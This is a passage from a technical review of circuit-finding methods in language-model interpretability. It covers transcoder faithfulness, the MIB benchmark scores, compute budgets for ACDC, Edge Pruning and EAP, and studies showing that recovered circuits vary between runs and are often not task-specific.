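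The memorised feature gives the right output for p but responds wrongly when p changes. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the first three entries sum to 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1). If the first entry falls to 0.9, the true output is (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so unless other features make up the difference, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

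The Jacobian, a matrix of the slopes of each output with respect to each input, makes the difference visible without moving far from p. For the first three entries, the network and the memorised feature have these Jacobians:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network: y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network: y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Memorised feature: y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorised feature: y₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
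| Memorised feature: y₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the full matrices would take too much compute in a large model, but comparing how the MLP and transcoder respond to small random changes gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorised feature and left only slight distortions in the others.

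Matching Jacobians may not transfer easily to language models. A transcoder could learn features with large weights that barely activate, which would bring its Jacobian closer to the model's without making its mechanism more faithful. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads a concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the model's Jacobian includes small effects from those other concepts, which a transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah describes the results as very preliminary. They show that unfaithful features can arise even in a simple network, but not how common they are in real ones.

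### A known mechanism in GPT-2 small

Another check is to build an attribution graph for a mechanism that researchers have already studied by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for the Greater-Than task. Earlier experiments had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the start year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then ran the prompt with about 100 different start years to see which years each important feature promoted.

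Some features matched the known mechanism. One promoted years above about 15 and strongly suppressed earlier ones. On ordinary text, it was active before the largest number in a sequence, including when the numbers were prices or percentages. Building the graph revealed these features without the hand-designed experiments used in the original study.

Other features didn't fit so well:

- The feature with the most influence on "18" strongly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the start year. It could promote 62 after a start year of 90.
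- One feature contributed only when the start year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a general comparison.
- One of the more influential features did the opposite of the task. It was active for start years below 27 and promoted small numbers over large ones.
- Another promoted even years after odd start years. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons".

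A broad feature could still help produce the right answer if others correct it for particular start years. The maps show each feature in isolation, so they don't show how well the features work together. Choosing the features from a single prompt may also have brought in irrelevant ones. Goodfire calculated the features' contributions to the logits but didn't perturb them in the original model. The replication therefore supports the CLT as a way to find relevant features, but not the claim that GPT-2 small uses these features to compare years.

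### Planning a word before writing it

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the last word of the next line and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test for planning in open models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Their test requires that an internal representation of the planned word cause the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

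Predicting the word from the model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could predict its later outputs even if it did no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places where a researcher can decode a rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes the rhyme the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. In a simple test, the model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a" here, it has to anticipate "accountant". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

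The graphs contained features for the planned word, and interventions confirmed that these features mattered. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five on examples the models had failed made them much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which is more common and so a natural default. Setting random features to zero occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them never improved it.

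To test the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature raises the logit for "an" directly, the researchers changed the planned-word features while holding all others fixed. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features, including those that promote "a" or "an". Tests on the choice between "is" and "are" gave similar results, but tests on "el" and "la" in Spanish were less successful.

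Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. The larger models' graphs showed features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features made the model attend back to that position and retrieve the sound. The researchers suppressed these rhyme features and injected those from another couplet, using strengths they had found by hand. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match. It normally produced full rhymes about 60% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of forward planning.

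To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written during the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme from each. The steering worked about equally often, so the words written during the intervention hadn't made the new rhyme easier to reach. The intervention changed those words, but that alone didn't show that the model was preparing for the rhyme.

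The larger models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. Some features promoted a particular word before the point at which the model would write it. Activating them in the middle of simple stories sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "in the night". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect depended heavily on the strength of the intervention.

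*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It also requires evidence of both forward and backward planning, but measures them differently. The two studies could therefore disagree because of their measures as well as their models. Neither shows that every model that can rhyme plans the line around its last word.

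## Comparing benchmark scores and computing cost

Most comparisons so far were made by people proposing one of the methods, and the prompts, ablations and circuit sizes differ between comparisons. The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues tests many methods in the same way. It measures how closely a circuit matches the model but not how long the circuit took to find, so the compute each method needs has to be estimated separately.

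### Tasks and circuit sizes

MIB tests circuits on four tasks:

- Indirect object identification, as in the sentence about Mary and John.
- Arithmetic, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"
- Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt has just stated.
- Grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark includes only model-task pairs where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on private test prompts. For the first task, these prompts contain names that don't appear in the public data. The colour questions have only 110 training prompts and 50 private test prompts, so small differences in their scores mean little.

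Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so MIB requires nine circuits from each method, with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges. MIB converts other granularities into edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and each dimension of a node's output counts as an equal share of those edges. In GPT-2 small, for example, a first-layer head has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so each of the 768 dimensions of its output counts as about half an edge.

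Counting all of a node's connections puts node circuits at a disadvantage. The four smallest circuit sizes for GPT-2 small allow at most 325 edges, so a node circuit at these sizes can't include even one first-layer head. An edge method can keep only the few connections of that head that matter and use the remaining edges elsewhere. The rule is reasonable, since keeping a node does keep all its connections, but a person might still find ten heads easier to understand than 300 edges.

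### Two scores from one curve

Plotting faithfulness f against the share of edges kept, k, gives a curve for each method. MIB summarises it with two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Suppose faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 for the empty circuit to 1 at 10% of the edges, then to 1.2 at 50%, and falls back to 1 for the full model:

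| Share of edges | Average faithfulness | Average distance from 1 | Added to CPR | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10–50% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 50–100% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.04 | 0.14 |

Faithfulness above 1 improves CPR and worsens CMD, so circuits that do the task better than the model score well on CPR, but a good CMD requires behaving like the model. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, so on average its circuits prefer the right name about three times as strongly as the model does. MIB also ranks the most helpful edges first for CPR, but the edges with the largest absolute scores first for CMD.

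The integral gives every percentage point of edges the same weight, so very small circuits hardly affect either score. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of 0.015. For GPT-2 small, 1% is 325 edges, more than most people would want to read. A low CMD therefore mostly shows that a method works at sizes too large for a person to study.

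### Results for indirect object identification

The table gives CMD for several methods, using counterfactual ablation. Exact edge patching ablates each edge in turn and ranks them by measured effect.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |

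Random circuits score about 0.75 because their faithfulness stays near 0 until they contain most of the model. For example, if faithfulness is 0 until the circuit contains half the edges and then rises linearly to 1, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Attribution patching on nodes scores 0.38 on GPT-2 small and 0.29 on Llama-3.1 8B, far worse than EAP, at least partly because of how MIB counts nodes.

On Qwen-2.5, exact patching scores far below EAP-IG, which only approximates it. This may be because patching one edge at a time can miss edges that back each other up, while EAP-IG sometimes detects them. Suppose two edges carry activations a and b, both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the metric is the smaller of 1 and a + b. Patching either edge alone leaves the metric at 1, so both edges get a score of 0 and drop out of the circuit. EAP-IG blends the two prompts, which lowers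 a and b together. Once both are below 0.5, the metric falls with a slope of 1 with respect to each activation. This covers half of the path, so each edge gets a score of about 0.5. The benchmark scores alone aren't enough to confirm that such backups explain the Qwen-2.5 result.

The choice of replacement activations also affects the score. EAP scores 0.03 on GPT-2 small with counterfactual activations, which the test also uses. It scores 0.29 with mean activations and 0.30 with the trained constants of optimal ablation. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether the search used the same ablation as the test.

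### A model with a known circuit

MIB also includes a transformer from InterpBench, a collection of small models that researchers trained to carry out known algorithms in chosen components. These models should be more like ordinary transformers than the compiled ones used to test ACDC, because their weights come from training. Since the correct edges are known, MIB can score a circuit-finding method by the area under its ROC curve, where higher is better.

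| Method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |

This ranking is quite different from the ranking by CMD. EAP with mean activations recovers the known circuit better than EAP with counterfactual ones, though its CMD on GPT-2 small is about ten times as large. Blending activations recovers the known circuit best, but its CMD on the hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B is 0.37, compared with 0.22 for blending inputs. Results from one small model aren't enough to show which method is better at finding true circuits, but they add to the evidence that recovering the right edges and matching the model's output are separate goals.

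### The 2025 shared task and RelP

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these scores, and three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) got their best results by averaging the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning mask trained from EAP-IG's scores. Over three combinations of model and task, this entry had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, while both had an average CMD of 0.03. Averaging only the three gradient methods left CPR at 1.59, so most of the gain seems to come from the Edge Pruning mask. The team also chose its training settings to do well on CPR and CMD, which makes the improvement a little less impressive.

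In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they chose edges. An edge's score could be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and removed edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges, because ranking by absolute score can include too many edges that oppose the answer. Their entry had some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. But it scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

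Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and that the best choice depends on which score is used. They did not compare running times. MIB's leaderboard remains open, so later entries may have scored higher than the ones they discuss.

The claim that RelP leads the benchmark also needs some qualification. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls it the best attribution method on MIB, based on tests with Llama-3.1 8B only:

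| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Science, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Science, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RelP has the best score on three tasks, but it ties with other methods on two of them, and its average is the same as EAP's. The paper reports the best of several RelP variants, averaged over three runs, while the scores for the other methods come from Mueller and colleagues. RelP also doesn't save computation compared with EAP, since both need only one backward pass. The stronger argument for RelP is its performance on single neurons, which this part of the benchmark doesn't test.

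### Why feature circuits have no rank

These tables leave out sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs, which would be hard to add fairly. The first problem is how to measure circuit size. Gemma-2 2B's public SAEs have 16,384 features for a vector of 2,304 numbers. If one feature counted as 1/16,384 of a node, a circuit of 100 features would look tiny, even though someone would have to interpret all 100. Counting an error node as one more feature would understate the circuit's size, because an error node holds a whole vector. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so it is unclear how many edges it should count as.

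Another difference is that MIB ablates parts of the original model over a set of prompts, whereas an attribution graph describes a replacement model on one prompt. The graph's faithfulness score would depend heavily on how the test treated the error nodes. One could instead score every method on how well it predicts the effects of new interventions on the original model, but a list of heads and a graph of named features would still give different kinds of prediction.

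### A budget for one behaviour and for a hundred

To compare costs, suppose a researcher has 200 pairs of prompts for each behaviour and rents H100 GPUs. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so we can measure each method's computation in forward passes on one prompt.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with eight heads each. If every head has separate query, key and value inputs, as in the count for GPT-2 small, the model has 74,218 edges.

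| Method | Work for one behaviour | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | 6.5 million | 14.8 million |
| Edge Pruning | 3,000 training steps with 20 prompts each | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| EAP-IG | Seven forward and five backward passes | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 800 | 800 |

The figure for Edge Pruning is based on computation equal to five forward passes per prompt: one for the original model, one for the counterfactual, and three for running the masked model forwards and backwards. The batch size of 20 follows Mondorf and colleagues, who used it for GPT-2. Other variants can take more computation. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for finding and using circuits, includes an EAP variant whose integration path adapts to the model. This variant takes about twice as long as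 EAP-IG. The library's information-bottleneck mask goes through the training prompts 1,000 times by default, for a total of 600,000 forward passes, though the researcher doesn't have to write counterfactuals.

The next table converts this work into GPU time. Earlier studies measured the GPT-2 times for ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP with 200 examples on an H100. EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. Gemma 2 2B has roughly 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so we assume each pass takes 20 times as long.

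| Method | GPT-2, one behaviour | GPT-2, 100 behaviours | Gemma, one behaviour | Gemma, 100 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 520 hours | 240 hours | 24,000 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 77 hours | 15 hours | 1,500 hours |
| EAP-IG | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| EAP | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | 80 seconds | 2 hours |

The Gemma estimates are rough, and the one for Edge Pruning is probably too low. Edge Pruning took about 1,500 times as many GPU-hours on CodeLlama-13B as on GPT-2 small, although CodeLlama-13B has only about 110 times as many parameters.

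All these methods must start again for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to avoid this by training a single policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 edges, and the policy then removes edges in batches of up to 30, checking the circuit's output after each batch. The trained policy also worked on seven behaviours outside its training set, but its circuits were large. For a simple syllogism, the circuit had 1,175 edges and scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match by KL divergence. A little extra training on that behaviour reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised the score to 0.92. Khadka acknowledges that separate searches still find smaller circuits with less computation, so this approach doesn't yet reduce the computation needed for a hundred behaviours.

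### When a dictionary pays for itself

A transcoder dictionary takes a lot of computing to train, but researchers can reuse it to study many behaviours. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 GPU-hours. A GPT-2 CLT with 590,000 features, the size Goodfire trained, has about a twentieth as many weights, so training it on the same billion tokens should take about 11 GPU-hours. Both figures assume very efficient training. Judging by Draye and colleagues' training run, it could take about seven times as long in practice.

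Each behaviour also needs its own graphs. At 1,000 active features per prompt, graphs for ten prompts take 10,000 backward passes, or about two minutes on GPT-2 small and 33 minutes on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how many behaviours a researcher would have to study before training a CLT used less GPU time than the alternative.

| Alternative | Model | Efficient training | Training takes seven times as long |
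|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | GPT-2 small | 3 | 15 |
| ACDC | Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 7 |
| Edge Pruning | GPT-2 small | 15 | About 100 |
| Edge Pruning | Gemma 2 2B | 15 | About 100 |

The CLT takes more GPU time than EAP or EAP-IG however many behaviours are studied, because computing the ten graphs alone takes longer than either method. Anyone who can use a public dictionary avoids the training, and the graphs then take less GPU time than Edge Pruning even for a single behaviour.

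People's time is likely to matter more than any of this. Patel and colleagues estimate that annotating one attribution graph takes one to two hours. At ten graphs per behaviour, that is about 15 hours per behaviour, or 1,500 hours for a hundred behaviours. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that researchers have increasingly automated finding a circuit, but explaining it still largely requires human analysis. For circuits of heads, this might also take 15 hours per behaviour, though that is only a guess.

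If an hour of a researcher's time costs $60 and a GPU-hour $3, then 15 hours of reading costs as much as 300 GPU-hours. On Gemma 2 2B, that is 20 times the cost of finding the circuit with Edge Pruning and slightly more than the cost of finding it with ACDC. A CLT that took 210 GPU-hours to train would pay for itself if it saved 10.5 hours of reading, or about six minutes for each of a hundred behaviours. At seven times the training cost, it would have to save about 44 minutes per behaviour. Whether named features save that much time therefore matters more than how long the dictionary takes to train. Automated grouping could reduce the reading considerably, but somebody still has to check the groups.

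### The largest models so far

The next table lists the largest models of known size on which the studies discussed so far used each method.

| Method | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
| EAP, EAP-IG and RelP on edges | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Edge masks | CodeLlama-13B |
| Circuits of neurons or SAE features | Gemma-2 9B |
| Attribution graphs | Qwen3-14B |

Seth and colleagues also tested their version of ACDC on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but only at the level of whole components. The most capable model whose circuits have been traced is probably Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024, which was studied with attribution graphs. Anthropic hasn't published its size. The public dictionaries for GPT-OSS 20B and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 should make it possible to build attribution graphs for still larger open models.

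## Checking whether a recovered circuit is stable and specific

Even if a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95, another run of the search, another set of prompts or another method might find a different circuit that scores just as well. The original circuit might also consist mostly of parts that the model needs for any text, in which case it explains little about the behaviour being studied.

The usual procedure can't show whether a circuit is stable or specific. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that this procedure averages scores over a whole dataset and returns one circuit, even if the model handles some of the prompts differently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) states that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and cites a study in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that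 EAP-IG found.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

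They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One reason is that the same neuron can often be interpreted as more than one gate. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count values above 0.3 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 0.7. Each interpretation is acceptable if the later neurons can be interpreted in a way that fits it.

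When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, and many of the 85 circuits are probably small variations on one another. But choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a model has circuits for the same task with no parts in common.

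### Components that take over after ablation

In language models, one source of this non-uniqueness is backup components, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which take over after an ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this takeover the Hydra effect.

A backup head can make a circuit faithful but misleading. Suppose head A normally supplies the answer, and head B does so only when A is missing. A circuit that includes B but not A can still reproduce the answer, because ablating A activates B. That circuit describes how the model works when A is ablated, not how it normally works. Measuring each head's direct contribution to the logits in an unmodified run would show that B contributes almost nothing.

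### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated whether circuits with different edges use different mechanisms. In their task, a model reads a list of unrelated words that starts to repeat, such as A B C D … A B C, and has to continue with D. The counterfactual replaces the repeated words with random ones.

The team drew the words from four bands based on their frequency in the model's training data. For a control condition, they sampled from all four bands. The copying rule was the same throughout, and the words in each band had the same distribution of lengths. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

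These circuits were good by the usual standards. Each circuit in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Every circuit outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges, and removing a circuit almost always reduced accuracy to zero.

However, the edges varied greatly between runs. The overlap columns below show the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The other two columns come from a transfer test.

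| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

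Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. Someone who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily conclude that the model copies the two kinds of word differently.

The transfer test suggests that edges found in only one band are not specialized for that band. The team started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. If the added edges were specialized for rare words, they should have helped much more on rare words than on common ones, but they helped almost equally on both. By contrast, adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The small advantage on a circuit's own band disappeared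 under zero ablation, but this is weak evidence because zero ablation left the larger models barely able to do the task.

In the models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Induction heads and the heads that supply them with the previous token were especially common in the part of the circuit shared by all conditions. This fits what researchers knew about how transformers copy sequences.

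Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. The team attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A circuit found on common words may therefore omit edges needed for rare words, even if the mechanism is the same.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

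The differences between these circuits are visible only with edge-level evaluation, which keeps exactly the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit contains one of those edges, an edge-level test replaces the other 49 with counterfactual values, while a source-level test leaves all 50 intact.

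For Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points for Pythia-70M. A source-level test can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It also hides differences between circuits, because two circuits with few edges in common may still use most of the same components.

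Source-level scores are reasonable for a claim about components, such as "these 20 heads are enough for the task". But if a study presents a graph of specific connections, the relevant test is at the edge level.

### Could the method detect a real difference?

Finding no separate mechanisms is weak evidence that none exist unless the method can detect them. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating the later attention heads impaired only copying, and ablating the later MLPs impaired only the memorised answers.

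The same procedure separated the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules and 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control is useful but easy, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

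The team also extracted 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement. Edges specific to one band again helped almost as much on the other bands, but rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger. In one of the five models, the advantage on a circuit's own band was small but statistically significant, at 1.9 points.

Both tasks used the same family of fairly small models, and the study varied only word frequency. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so the transfer test would not detect whether the model used an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words.

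### Can several circuits describe one mechanism?

One reply to these findings is that non-uniqueness often doesn't matter, because the circuits describe the same mechanism in different ways. The copying results support this. The full list of edges changes from run to run, but the explanation stays the same, with some heads recording the previous token and induction heads using that record.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic version of the reply, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

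However, matching outputs don't show that two circuits use the same mechanism. One network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Perturbation tests can distinguish such mechanisms. Here, erasing the signal for "both inputs are 1" would break only the first network.

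Bayat Makou and colleagues tested internal states by copying the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This is better evidence than matching accuracy, but the figures come from late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. The swaps therefore show that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but provide less evidence about how the model found it.

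It can also be a mistake to assume that two circuits describe the same computation because they share a component. Franco and colleagues found that a name mover head uses different signals for different name orders, so two circuits can both contain that head and still describe different computations.

### Does the circuit belong to this task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit was the set of units kept for at least half of the prompts.

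They measure consistency as the average share of a prompt's own units that belong to the task's circuit. If a prompt has 20 units and 15 are in the task's circuit, its share is 75%. They measure specificity as the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost by ablating each of the other tasks' circuits. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when the addition circuit is ablated, and by an average of 55 points when another task's circuit is ablated, the specificity gap is 5 points.

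| Units | Scoring method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they shared few neurons across prompts. Both patterns remained with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

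The result for components is partly due to how few there are. For indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B, a typical prompt's EAP-IG circuit has 24 components, about 22 of which are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits with 22 of them must share at least 18. Removing that many blocks would probably damage almost any behaviour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the specificity gap was also small in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contained many more heads.

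Components that appeared in only one of two tasks' circuits were usually not specific to that task, since ablating them hurt other tasks at least as much. Addition was an exception. When the components found only in its circuit were ablated, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

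### The same test with SAE features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features on Gemma 2 2B and found that the features behaved much like neurons. Average consistency was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. The specificity gaps were 28% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. Feature circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons in neuron circuits.

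The indirect object task shows why low consistency isn't always a fault. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This is reasonable because a feature for "Mary" has no role in a sentence about Anna. Grouping features by role before measuring consistency might show more agreement.

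The feature results cover only one model, and the study didn't test cross-layer transcoders. None of its tasks required long answers or several steps of written reasoning.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an earlier attempt to replace informal judgements with statistical tests. They used three strict ones:

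- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
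|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits in trained models did poorly, although Shi and colleagues stress that they are far from random subgraphs. Removing 20% of the edges from two of these circuits barely changed how well they matched the model, so they could be improved.

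The equivalence test is also a poor measure of how closely a circuit matches the model. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on every sentence and the circuit's is 3.4, the circuit fails because it scores lower every time. A circuit that scores 7 on half of the sentences and 0 on the rest would pass. A pass also means only that the test found no significant problem, so circuits are more likely to pass when researchers use fewer prompts.

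### Checks for a new circuit

These studies suggest five checks to run before calling a subgraph "the circuit" for a behaviour:

1. Repeat the extraction with new prompts, including paraphrases. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. If possible, use a second method as well.
2. Keep the edges that recur in most runs, then measure the faithfulness of this smaller circuit at edge level.
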